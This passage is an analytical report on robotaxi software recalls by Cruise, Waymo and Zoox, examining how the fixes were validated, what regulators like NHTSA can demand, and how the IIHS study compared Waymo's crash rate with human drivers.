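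Zoox explained how this led to a collision in a public statement, quoted at length in *Zoox issues software recall following Las Vegas incident* (James, 2025). The robotaxi slowed and steered right, presumably to pass behind the other car. But the other car stopped at the side of the road, and the robotaxi braked hard and hit it. Zoox described the car in that statement as "quickly approaching", while its filing is about vehicles that creep forward. Anyone recreating the scene would need to know which is right.

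The affected software had been in use since August 2024, about eight months before the crash. Zoox's account of the fix is the most detailed of the four:

- On 8 April it paused all driverless operations.
- On 10 April it used simulation and analysis to establish that the problem occurred only above 40 mph, and resumed driving in slower areas.
- On 11 April it confirmed the cause and began testing an update, both in simulation and on test vehicles with human drivers.
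- On 15 April the update passed the company's safety clearance process.
- On 16 and 17 April Zoox installed it on all 270 affected vehicles.

Zoox did not report how many simulations it ran, how far the test vehicles drove or what counted as a pass.

The word "confident" matters because a forecast that gives the true outcome a low probability can still score well on minFDE, as with the pedestrian at the kerb. A better check would be to test the model's calibration by collecting all the forecasts it rated at 95% and counting how many came true. Zoox could publish the result without releasing any logs, although good calibration across all traffic could still hide overconfidence about driveways.

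### How the four cases compare

| Recall | Vehicles | Earliest recalled software before the crash | Crash to fix | Testing of the fix described in the filing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, June 2022 | 80 | 3 weeks | 33 days | No method given |
| Cruise, March 2023 | 300 | 10 weeks | 2 days | No method given |
| Waymo, December 2023 | 444 | almost 21 months | 9 days to start, 32 to finish | "Evaluated", no details |
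| Zoox, April 2025 | 270 | about 8 months | 9 days | Simulation and test vehicles |

In the bus and pickup cases, the system failed to predict a danger. In the other two, it predicted a conflict that did not happen, and the car's attempt to avoid it contributed to a collision. A false alarm is often safer than a missed danger, but stopping in the middle of a junction or swerving towards the roadside can also be dangerous.

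Calling these prediction failures is partly a matter of judgement. In the first Cruise crash, the reflexive planner made the car brake, and the bus crash began when part of an object the car was tracking went out of view. A different planner might have handled the same predictions safely.

### One crash in 123,560 left turns

Only one of the four filings gives the number of times the vehicles had performed the manoeuvre that went wrong. Cruise reported in 2022 that one such incident had occurred in "over 123,560" driverless unprotected left turns. The estimated rate of one in 123,560 is very uncertain because it is based on a single event.

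The rule of three covers only records with no failures. For a record with one, statisticians can use the exact, or Clopper-Pearson, interval. Let n be the number of turns and p the chance of such a crash in each. The lower limit is the rate at which the chance of seeing at least one crash would be only 2.5%, and the upper limit is the rate at which the chance of seeing no more than one would be 2.5%:

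- Lower limit: 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.025
- Upper limit: (1 − p)ⁿ + n × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.025

The solutions are about p = 0.0253/n and p = 5.57/n. With n = 123,560, the 95% interval runs from about 1 in 4.9 million turns to about 1 in 22,000. A fleet that makes 10,000 such turns a day would have about one crash every 16 months at the low end of the interval and about one every two days at the high end.

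Even this wide interval assumes that the turns were independent, but a small fleet in one city makes many of its turns at the same junctions and at similar times of day. If few of those junctions had a bus lane where drivers speed, the 123,560 turns would provide much less evidence about this danger than the same number of independent turns.

The interval is also valid only if the software did not change. Cruise did not report which releases made the turns, but the recalled one had been in use for only three weeks. Even if all 80 cars had driven every day, each would have had to make about 74 unprotected left turns a day to reach the total in that time. That rate is unlikely for a service that Templeton describes as running at night, so the count very probably includes turns by older releases. Those turns can be used to estimate the recalled release's failure rate only if the older releases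 handled unprotected left turns in the same way.

Cruise also stopped making these turns because of the crash, so it had not fixed the number of turns in advance. If the count ended with the crash, the upper limit becomes about 1 in 33,500. This is a smaller problem than the others, but it means the interval depends on how Cruise collected the data as well as on the two numbers it published.

Most importantly, the denominator counts every unprotected left turn, including those with no speeding car nearby. If only one of the 123,560 turns involved a driver who sped along a turn lane and then went straight, the system would have failed in the only such case. If a thousand did, it would have handled 999 of them. Cruise's figure is consistent with both possibilities, so it doesn't show how well the model predicts what such drivers will do.

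### Two cars and one tow truck

A fleet's failures are not independent because its cars run the same software. In the Waymo collisions, two cars hit the same unusual vehicle a few minutes apart.

By a rough calculation, a second collision so soon after the first would be very unlikely if the failures were independent. Waymo had driven over 10 million driverless miles by February 2024, so two collisions of this type would be about one per 5 million miles. If all 444 cars were on the road, averaging 15 mph, and the collisions were five minutes apart, the cars would have covered 555 miles in between. The chance of another collision in that distance is only about 1 in 9,000. A much better explanation is that the cars shared a weakness and the tow truck was still on the road.

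Because the two collisions involved the same tow truck, they count as only one observation of how often Waymo's cars meet a pickup in this position, but as two of how the software responds to it. The software failed in both reported encounters. Other Waymo cars may have passed the truck safely, but the company did not report whether any did.

Cruise, Waymo and Zoox all reported that 100% of their recalled units had the defect. A faulty batch of mechanical parts may affect only some cars, but every car running the same software has the same weakness. Human drivers also make similar mistakes, but they differ in eyesight, attention and habits, so one driver may avoid a hazard that another hits. In a robotaxi fleet, a carnival procession or an unusual road closure could cause the same error in car after car until someone intervenes. A thousand cars may therefore collect miles a thousand times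 as fast as one car, while independent evidence accumulates more slowly than the miles.

Shared software also makes repairs faster. Templeton points out that a company can install one correction on every car, whereas a person who learns from a crash does not teach other drivers.

### What the filings leave out

None of the companies reported whether its test logs contained scenes like the one that led to the crash, or how its prediction model had scored on them. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the logs lacked such scenes, the scoring method failed to catch the model's errors on them, or the company released the software despite a bad score.

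Cruise's cars encountered articulated buses every day, so its logs almost certainly contained many, though perhaps few in which the rear section blocked the car's view of the front section just before the bus braked. Waymo's logs could easily have lacked a pickup facing backwards at a steady angle. Cars edge out of driveways and stop all the time, so Zoox is less likely to have had no examples, unless it had done little driving above 40 mph.

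Outsiders also cannot tell how Cruise established that either of its failures "would not recur". The simplest test would be to run the new software on a recording of the crash. A stronger test would run it on thousands of variations with different speeds, positions and timings, which Templeton describes as a common practice called fuzzing. Engineers would also need to check that the fix had not made the car worse elsewhere, for example by making it brake for buses that were moving normally. Each test supports a different claim, and none can show that the chance of another failure is zero. Cruise was more careful in its public account of the bus crash than in its filing, writing that test results "indicated" that this specific issue would not recur.

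The recall form has no field for test results. It has one for how the new component differs from the old one, where Cruise wrote both times that "the updated software is a new release". NHTSA's letter acknowledging the Zoox recall, *ADS Software Error May Cause Crash* (2025), summarises the company's report and describes no test by the agency.

NHTSA may see more than it publishes, since Cruise and Waymo both met its staff several times before filing. But it relies on company data too. When it closed a separate investigation into hard braking by Zoox cars, its evidence included Zoox data showing that the incidents had stopped after an update (*Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles*, 2025). NHTSA can reopen the question if later incidents cast doubt on a fix. It did so for a Waymo update in November 2026, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

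### The companies' defence

The companies replied that these events were rare and mostly minor. Waymo called the chance of meeting such a towed vehicle "exceptionally low". Three of the four recalls involved no injuries, and the fourth involved a crash that police blamed mainly on the other driver. No prediction model can anticipate everything other road users do, including speeding and towing vehicles badly.

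The companies also have a good case that private data helped them respond quickly. An operator that has recorded a crash can rerun the moments before it, find the error and search its other logs for similar cases. Cruise identified the combination of position, speed and timing behind the bus crash. Within two days, Zoox found the speed above which its problem occurred, so it could keep driving in slower areas while it worked on a fix. An outside researcher with a public dataset could not have done either, because the dataset would not include the crash or the company's software.

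These four recalls are strong evidence that private logs help engineers diagnose known failures, but weaker evidence that private tests find failures in advance, because in each case the company changed the software after a collision. The tests may have caught many other faults before release, but there is no public count of them.

The bus crash caused little harm partly because the car was travelling slowly and the vehicle in front was a bus. The same delay in braking could have caused much more harm at a higher speed or behind a smaller vehicle.

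Claims of rarity are also hard to check. In November 2023, in a case outside these four, Cruise recalled its fleet after a car dragged a pedestrian. Fortune (2023) reported the company's estimate that, without the recall's update, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. That spring, Cruise had reported just over a million driverless miles, probably too few to produce this estimate by counting crashes. It would have needed a model of how often the circumstances arise, and outsiders would need to see that model to judge the estimate.

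### Recalls as a selected sample

Four recalls cannot show how often prediction models fail, because they leave out wrong predictions that other drivers compensated for or that caused only a sharp stop. Companies also fix many safety problems in ordinary software updates without filing anything. Templeton argues that the recall process is too cumbersome to use for every such update.

Whether a crash leads to a recall depends partly on negotiation. Cruise called its 2022 filing voluntary and said it was made in deference to NHTSA, but Shepardson reports that the regulator considered the filing legally required. In March 2025 Zoox recalled software that had "incorrectly anticipated a collision" and braked too hard. Zoox had told NHTSA that its preliminary view was that this was not a defect, and it filed partly because of the regulator's position. Cruise also disagreed with NHTSA about unexpected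 braking but filed a recall to resolve the investigation (Cruise, 2024). The fix changed perception and planning as well as prediction, so the number of prediction recalls depends on how the term is defined.

The amount of evidence behind each recall also varies widely, even though each counts as one recall. Cruise's bus recall followed one crash. Before Cruise's braking recall, NHTSA had analysed 7,632 reports of hard braking and found 10 crashes, according to ABC News' *US closes one of 2 probes into behavior of GM Cruise*.

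More recent filings cover a different mix of problems. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2026) concerned a flooded road, and Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2026) concerned poor visibility near emergency scenes. Sinkewicz (2026), in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*, reported two more Waymo recalls in November 2026, over closed freeway lanes and manual traffic control. This doesn't show that prediction had improved, because the mix of recalls can change as fleets enter new places and regulators focus on new problems, even if the prediction model fails as often as before.

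## Waymo's school bus fix and what outsiders and regulators could check

When Cruise, Waymo and Zoox reported that they had fixed the faults behind those four recalls, outsiders had no record of their own to check the fixes against. For a later Waymo recall, they had footage from school bus cameras. In autumn 2025, Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly drove past stopped school buses in Austin, Texas, where every school bus has cameras to catch drivers who do this. Waymo tested a fix privately and installed it on every affected car, and the cameras were still recording afterward.

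### From Atlanta to Austin

US drivers must generally stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing or its stop arm (a folding stop sign) is extended, because children may be crossing. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta approached a stopped bus from a side street. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and continued along its other side.

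NHTSA learned of this from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's cars were then driving about two million miles a week, so the agency thought it very likely that there had been other incidents.

The Atlanta case also led the Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) to review its own footage. A district police official said its bus drivers had reported nothing, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. The district found 19 violations. Hoodline's *Austin Schools Blast Waymo After 19 Robotaxis Blow Past Buses* (2025) dates the clips between 19 August and 14 November.

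*Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter to Waymo from Austin ISD's lawyers dated 20 November, describes one car that passed a school bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road. The lawyers demanded that Waymo stop driving during the hours when students travel to and from school, but Waymo refused.

### What Waymo changed

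Waymo explained the problem in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with NHTSA on 10 December. Waymo's cars are designed not to block priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August, which most of the fleet received in mid-September, changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, the software could treat a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car could drive on to clear the path.

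Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, and its engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. On 30 October a safety committee decided to release a hotfix, an urgent update outside the normal schedule. Waymo installed it on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November, "following successful validation" that the filing does not describe.

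A change to the prediction method therefore triggered the recalled behaviour, but Waymo did not say that the predictions had become less accurate. They may have improved on average and still exposed a weakness in the rule about blocking buses. An open-loop test would probably not have found this problem, because it appears only when the car acts on a prediction. The remedy Waymo described changes the rule so that a car no longer prioritises clearing the way over staying stopped for a school bus.

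The defect may not explain all of the district's cases either. Waymo linked 12 citations to it, so even if all 12 came from Austin, at least seven of the 19 filmed violations were not among them. The filing does not mention these other violations. Some may have happened before the recalled software reached the cars, or Waymo may have found a different cause.

### A failure after the fix

No one has shown that the failures after the fix were prediction errors. In the only failure investigators have described in detail, a person gave the car a wrong answer.

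On 12 January 2026 an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for an oncoming school bus. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes what followed. The car sent a query to a remote assistance agent in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent replied "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally, four of them before the Waymo car moved off.

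In a "successful validation," Waymo could have run the new software through thousands of simulated bus stops without a failure and still missed this case, unless the simulation included a remote agent who sometimes makes mistakes.

In early December the district lent Waymo seven school buses and a car park for a four-hour test with two of the company's cars. But Waymo "had another two or three violations" afterwards, the district's transport director says in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

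### What the bus cameras show about the fix

Five of the 19 violations in the district's letter came after 5 November, when Waymo assured the district that software updates were in place. These five are weak evidence against the fix, because Waymo did not finish installing it until 17 November and the cars involved may not have received it.

The later cases are more informative. The district had counted 24 violations by mid-January, according to School Transportation News, although Education Week (2026) gives 23. Using the higher figure, 19 violations occurred in the 13 weeks before Waymo finished installing the fix and five in the eight weeks after. If we exclude three of those eight weeks for the Thanksgiving and Christmas holidays, the rate fell from about 1.5 to about 1 violation per school week.

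A drop of that size could easily be chance. The later period had five of the 18 school weeks, so if the true rate had not changed, each of the 24 violations would have had a 5/18 chance of occurring in it. The probability that five or fewer would occur then is about 31%, or about 6% without adjusting for holidays. The footage therefore shows that illegal passing continued after the fix, but not whether the fix made it much rarer. The calculation assumes that Waymo's cars met buses equally often in both periods. If the Austin fleet was growing, the fix worked better than these figures suggest.

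Waymo went beyond claiming a lower violation rate and said it believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). That is possible, because human drivers also commit many violations. The Austin district records just over 7,000 illegal passes a year by all drivers, or roughly 195 per school week if the school year has 36 weeks. One Waymo violation a week is about 0.5% of that. Waymo's cars were therefore better than average only if they made up more than about 0.5% of the vehicles that met a stopped school bus. The district's cameras count only violations, so they can't be used to calculate that percentage. Waymo knows how often its own cars met such a bus but has not published the figure.

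### A majority of a hidden total

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, which covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles, to examine whether the recall remedy was adequate. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026) reports that the agency found most of the incidents it had identified took place after Waymo finished installing the fix. NHTSA will also look for the causes of these later incidents. The query can lead to a new or wider recall, but opening it does not mean that NHTSA has found that the fix failed.

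Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that NHTSA's document lists eight citations from the Austin district but marks both the overall count and the number Waymo reported as confidential. Most of the violations that Austin had counted by mid-January came before the fix, so the post-fix incidents that make up most of NHTSA's count must include many from later months, from other cities or from Waymo's own reports.

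It is hard to tell whether the fix helped when we know only that "most" of the incidents came after it. The recalled software was in wide use for about two months, and about nine months of school passed between the fix and the query. Suppose NHTSA counted 100 incidents over those 11 months. If 55 came after the fix, the monthly rate fell from 22.5 to about 6, a drop of nearly three quarters, but if 90 did, the rate doubled from 5 to 10. These rates would also need adjusting for changes in how much the cars drove near schools.

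Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March". The lack of citations is better evidence for Austin, where every bus has cameras, than for places where a citation depends on someone seeing the car. The period also includes the summer holidays, when fewer school buses run. Austin's records could confirm or contradict the claim there, but only NHTSA and Waymo can compare it with incidents that led to no citation.

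### Two recalls over closed freeways

Waymo also issued two recalls in 2026 because its cars had driven into closed parts of freeways. In June it recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles after incidents in April and May in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. NHTSA wrote in its letter about that recall that the software might let a car enter a closed construction zone and continue at speed. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on an update.

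The November recall covers 4,488 vehicles, which appears to be the entire fleet. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, with no collisions or injuries. California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo then stopped freeway rides nationwide. The company had no software fix by the end of the month.

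It has not been established whether the two recalls concern the same defect. The behaviour is very similar. In the second recall, according to the company's description in Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a car may enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it. California's regulator called the incursions into construction zones "recurring". But the causes could differ. A car might fail to recognise a closed ramp in one case and misread a line of cones across a single lane in the other.

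Waymo's cars were back on freeways by October, so the company had presumably decided that some combination of new software and restrictions was safe enough. Either the cars in the autumn incidents already had the June update and Waymo missed something important when validating it, or they didn't have it and Waymo had lifted the restriction without the promised remedy. Waymo could show which is true by publishing the software version for each of the 11 incidents.

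These recalls do show a safer way to handle an unproven fix. When a company takes its cars off freeways, safety there does not depend on its validation being right. Waymo could have done the same around schools by accepting the district's request, which would have reduced service somewhat in the mornings and afternoons.

### What the US regulator can demand

Publishing logs is not the only way to let someone outside a company check its claims. A regulator can inspect them in confidence, and NHTSA has broad powers to do so. In NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent during the first school bus investigation, the agency required Waymo to provide, among other things:

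- the number of times each of its vehicles had met a stopped school bus
- video of each incident, starting at least 30 seconds before the possible violation
- a reconstruction of each incident that shows the car's planned paths beside the paths it predicted for other road users
- the software version involved, and every relevant change since March 2020
- all related tests and simulations, including drafts, with the measures and values used to assess "prediction performance"

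This request covers nearly everything missing from the recall filings. With complete answers, an investigator could calculate the failure rate per bus encounter, compare the rates before and after 17 November, and see whether the car's predictions or something else led to each incident. A company that fails to answer fully risks a fine of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

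Waymo can ask NHTSA to keep commercially sensitive answers confidential, but it must then supply a redacted copy for the public, which may contain little. In a separate investigation, opened after a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026 and caused minor injuries, NHTSA (2026) sent the company a similar list of questions. The public copy of Waymo's reply includes the agency's questions in full, but the spaces for the answers are blank.

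US manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so NHTSA usually investigates after something has gone wrong. European rules require earlier checks. Under EU Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which covers fully automated vehicles, an approval authority audits the manufacturer's safety management before the system goes into service. If the manufacturer relies on simulation, it has to show that the simulation is credible. After approval, the manufacturer must report safety-related events to the authorities. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, also requires an audit and reporting.

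In an audit of this kind, the auditor could have asked what "successful validation" meant before Waymo installed the hotfix. But the auditor would be reviewing the company's process, not repeating its tests. An auditor may find the company's procedure for choosing test scenes sound and still not notice that those scenes are based on the assumption that the remote agent is always right.

### What an auditor can verify and what the public can

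Austin's cameras could show when and where a Waymo car had passed a bus, but not which software it was running, what it had predicted or that it had asked a person for help. A regulator with Waymo's logs can find out all of this. Confidential access to the logs is therefore much better for explaining a failure than anything the public had in this case. It is probably also better than a public release of selected logs, because an investigator can keep asking for more.

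The main weakness of NHTSA's request is that the evidence comes from Waymo, the company under investigation. The request covers only incidents Waymo is aware of, so it cannot reveal a violation that Waymo's monitoring missed and nobody else reported. The school district's bus footage can reveal such a violation because the district collected it without Waymo's help. The footage also had a quick effect. Four days after the district's letter, NHTSA's defects office asked Waymo whether it had a fix and planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo's safety board decided on a recall eight days later.

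Confidential access is also slow, and outsiders have to trust whoever has it. NHTSA's first investigation lasted more than a year, and the cars kept driving during that time. When it ended, the public learned that most of the incidents had happened after the fix, but not how many incidents there had been.

However, an investigator can publish findings without publishing the underlying logs. The NTSB released the question the car sent, the agent's answer and a map of the scene less than two months after the January incident, while Waymo was a party to its investigation. NHTSA could similarly publish, for each software release, how many stopped school buses Waymo's cars met and how many they passed illegally. Anyone could then work out whether the fix had reduced the failure rate, and how certain that result was. National totals would reveal little about where and how much Waymo drives beyond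 the driverless mileage it already publishes.

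## Waymo's crash record and the independent IIHS study

Outsiders can work out a crash rate for Waymo's cars, although they could not work out a failure rate for them at school buses. US rules require companies to report crashes involving automated cars, and Waymo chooses to publish its driverless mileage, so researchers can compare its cars with human drivers without seeing any driving logs. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers, made this comparison in July 2026. It found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting crashes of the kind people normally report to the police.

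### How to build a crash rate

The comparison needs four numbers:

rate ratio = (Waymo crashes / Waymo miles) / (human crashes / human miles)

Data on Waymo's crashes come from reports under the Standing General Order (SGO), which NHTSA introduced in 2021 mainly to find defects. Waymo supplies its own mileage data. The figures for human drivers come from police records and government estimates of traffic.

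Robotaxi and human crash rates have to come from the same places and types of road to be comparable, because crash rates vary between cities and between freeways and ordinary streets. They also have to be calculated the same way. Waymo gives the example of two cars that each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. If a researcher compared a robotaxi that also crashes once in 100 miles with the 200-mile figure, it would look twice as dangerous as these drivers.

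The reporting threshold is the hardest thing to match. Until June 2025, the SGO covered almost any physical contact, while drivers in most of the places studied had to report a crash to the police only if it caused an injury or more than $1,000 in damage. People also fail to report many crashes that they should. About half of all US crashes, and a third of those with injuries, are missing from police records.

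### From 1,692 records to 64 crashes

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the IIHS study, started with 1,692 SGO records from July 2021 to December 2024. Many were updates or duplicates. For example, Cruise and its owner General Motors each filed a report on every Cruise crash. Removing the updates and duplicates left 977 incidents.

The researchers then read the companies' written accounts and excluded 239 incidents that happened off public roads, happened while a human was driving, or were not really crashes, such as a vehicle being hit by a parking gate arm. They also excluded two with no usable account, which left 736.

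For each of these, the three researchers asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. At least two of the three had to agree, and they discussed the cases where they did not. They answered "yes" for 80 crashes and "maybe" for 79. They kept both groups to avoid making the cars look safer than they were. Of these 159 crashes, 89 involved Waymo vehicles, and 64 of those vehicles had no human driver.

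Waymo's cars drove about 50 million driverless miles in this period. Human drivers covered about 222 billion miles in the same urban areas, excluding freeways, which Waymo's driverless cars did not yet use. Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, a ratio of 0.32 with a 95% interval from 0.25 to 0.40.

The result varied by city. The last column below gives intervals calculated from the paper's figures with the exact Poisson method, a standard method for counts of rare events.

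| City | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Crashes at the human rate | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 131 | 76% lower | 66% to 84% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 38 | 35% lower | 4% to 58% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 21 | 71% lower | 37% to 89% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 1.9 | 4% higher | 87% lower to 3.7 times as high |

The Austin figure is very uncertain because it rests on only two crashes. Pooling the cities had little effect on the overall result, even though Waymo drove most of its miles in Phoenix, where the human crash rate is high. Human drivers with Waymo's mix of cities would have had about 192 crashes. Waymo had 64, which is 67% fewer.

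Crashes with injuries were 81% less frequent, with an interval from 68% to 89%. This figure leaves out seven Waymo crashes in which the severity of any injury was unknown. If all seven had caused injuries, the reduction would still be about 72%.

### How much depends on the filter

The study would have reached the opposite conclusion without the judgement about police reports. Waymo's driverless cars were in 372 of the 736 crashes. Counting all 372 gives 7.4 crashes per million miles, which is 83% above the human rate. The rate drops to 88% below the human rate if only the 25 crashes that the researchers were sure about are included.

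The result therefore depends heavily on a subjective decision, but that decision would have to be badly wrong to change the conclusion. At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 203 crashes. For Waymo to match that rate, the researchers would need to have wrongly rejected 139 of the 308 crashes they considered too minor, or 45%. They noted police involvement in only 16% of the crashes they rejected across all companies. If that share applies to Waymo and every such crash should have counted, Waymo's rate would still be about 44% lower than the human rate.

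A bigger concern is that the companies write the accounts themselves, and nearly all contain redactions. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to sort the same kind of federal reports by type of crash. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but given the companies' accounts, the model classified only seven that way. Human readers may be harder to mislead, but the IIHS researchers also relied on these accounts to decide which vehicle had struck the other.

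Jang therefore used the contact points to study rear-end crashes. Among human drivers, there is one striking vehicle for each struck vehicle. Driverless cars struck another vehicle about once for every eight times they were struck. This supports IIHS's finding that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did. The comparison doesn't require mileage data, so it covers every company that files reports, but it cannot show how often any company's cars crash.

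IIHS did not check Waymo's mileage independently. Waymo would have had to overstate it more than threefold for its true crash rate to match that of human drivers. That is hard to believe, because the company publishes the figure by city and updates it regularly. Teoh and Kidd of IIHS also helped Waymo researchers and others write a checklist for studies of this kind, although IIHS decided for itself which crashes to count.

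### Waymo's own figures

Waymo published its own peer-reviewed comparison a year earlier. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covered 56.7 million rider-only miles, meaning miles with no human driver. The largest reduction relative to the human benchmarks was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

Waymo has since extended the comparison on a public web page to cover 271.3 million rider-only miles through June 2026. It reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury, 82% fewer with an airbag deployment in any vehicle, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. The 95% figure implies about three such crashes where human drivers would have had 58.

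The page's 82% and IIHS's 81% measure different things, although the figures are close. Waymo counts any alleged injury, while IIHS counts only injury crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police. Waymo also raises the human rate to allow for unreported crashes. If 32% go unreported, the true number is 1/0.68, or 1.47 times the reported one. As a result, both of Waymo's rates are about two and a half times IIHS's. Per million miles, Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes for its cars and 3.77 for human drivers, compared with IIHS's 0.28 and 1.49.

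The choice of human benchmark makes a large difference in San Francisco. IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland, and found 1.27 human injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo's human benchmark is 6.71. The allowance for unreported crashes explains only part of this gap. Waymo also weights its benchmark towards the streets where its cars drive most, and crash rates are higher in dense parts of a city.

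Waymo's approach is probably fairer for a service that drives mostly in the city centre, but it makes the benchmark harder for outsiders to judge. Waymo's San Francisco rate of 0.67 would be 47% below IIHS's lower figure for human drivers, compared with the 90% Waymo reports. The cars still do better than human drivers, but how much better is much less certain.

### Empty cars, bad drivers and insurance claims

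A driverless car is often empty, so fewer people are at risk when it crashes. Of the 64 Waymo vehicles in the IIHS study, 31 had nobody inside. 19% of the empty vehicles were in crashes with a known or possible injury, compared with 45% of the occupied ones. Jang found that empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap between automated and human-driven vehicles in the share of more severe crashes that injured someone.

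Waymo replies that its figures count injuries to anyone involved, including pedestrians and people in other cars, and that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside. This is a good answer to the claim that empty cars explain the whole result, and the IIHS data support it. If injuries had been as common in crashes of empty cars as of occupied ones, the reduction in crashes with a known or possible injury would be about 66% instead of about 75%. An empty car that injures nobody is also a real benefit, unless robotaxis add so much traffic that they cause more crashes overall.

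Another objection is that the human benchmark includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Teoh and colleagues accept that crashing less often than this average does not make a car "safe". Waymo responds that its cars replace this mix of drivers, and that nobody can calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers alone because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Both points are reasonable, but a passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a careful friend should not expect a 68% reduction.

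Driving conditions also differ, and neither comparison fully corrects for this. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. The researchers did not have mileage broken down by speed limit, so they could not tell how much of Waymo's advantage came from driving on slower streets.

*IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports that NAMIC, a US insurers' trade group, wants credible data on the frequency, severity, causes and repair costs of claims before its members price automated miles differently. A car that crashes less often could still be expensive to insure if each crash destroys costly sensors. APCIA (2026), another US insurers' group, wants its members to be able to identify the driving system and software in each vehicle. In Britain,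 an engineer at the research centre Thatcham Research told Insurance Times that no rule gives insurers access to a car's data after an incident.

Waymo can partly answer the insurers. The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo studied claims over about 25 million miles and found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than among human drivers. The claims data doesn't come from the SGO reports, so it is useful as separate evidence. But Swiss Re needed Waymo's cooperation, and an insurer cannot apply the result to another company's cars.

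### Companies that do not publish their miles

No US rule requires companies to report nationally how far their automated cars drive. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, but other companies publish little or nothing, so IIHS could not repeat its comparison for them. Zoox, for example, had ten crashes that people might have reported to the police, some of them with a human supervising. Its crash rate would be higher than that of human drivers if its cars drove two million miles in that time, but lower than Waymo's if they drove ten million.

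State rules have sometimes supplied the missing data. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared early driverless cars with human Uber drivers in San Francisco, using mileage that Waymo and Cruise had reported to a California regulator. It had about 1 million driverless miles from Waymo and 750,000 from Cruise, far too few to study serious injuries.

Jang used crash reports alone and found that driverless cars had a smaller share of crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, between 0.23 and 0.46 times the human share under the main definition. This is relevant to prediction because a car turning left has to judge what oncoming drivers will do. But the share could also be lower because other crashes were more common, or because the company chose routes with fewer difficult turns.

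The crash reports have weaknesses of their own:

- Companies describe damage vaguely, and some have redacted their whole account of a crash.
- The injury categories do not match those in police records.
- The reports do not distinguish a remote worker who steers the car from one who answers its questions.
- Waymo enters "none" as the driver of a driverless car, while Cruise entered a remote operator. A researcher who searches only for "none" finds almost nothing but Waymo crashes.
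- Companies often tow a car that can no longer drive itself, even after a minor crash. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated car was towed and 159 in which the other party's vehicle was.

The 2025 change to the SGO raised the damage threshold, which should remove many trivial reports. Teoh and colleagues also want companies to report mileage every month by location and to separate driverless miles from supervised ones. They consider it unsustainable to read every account by hand as fleets grow. Waymo supports better reporting, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026), but legislation on automated vehicles has stalled in Congress.

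### How many miles to compare deaths

Deaths are much rarer than other crash outcomes, so measuring their rate takes far more driving. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, calculated how far a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that it was safer than human drivers. The US rate was then 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the rule of three gives 3 / 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

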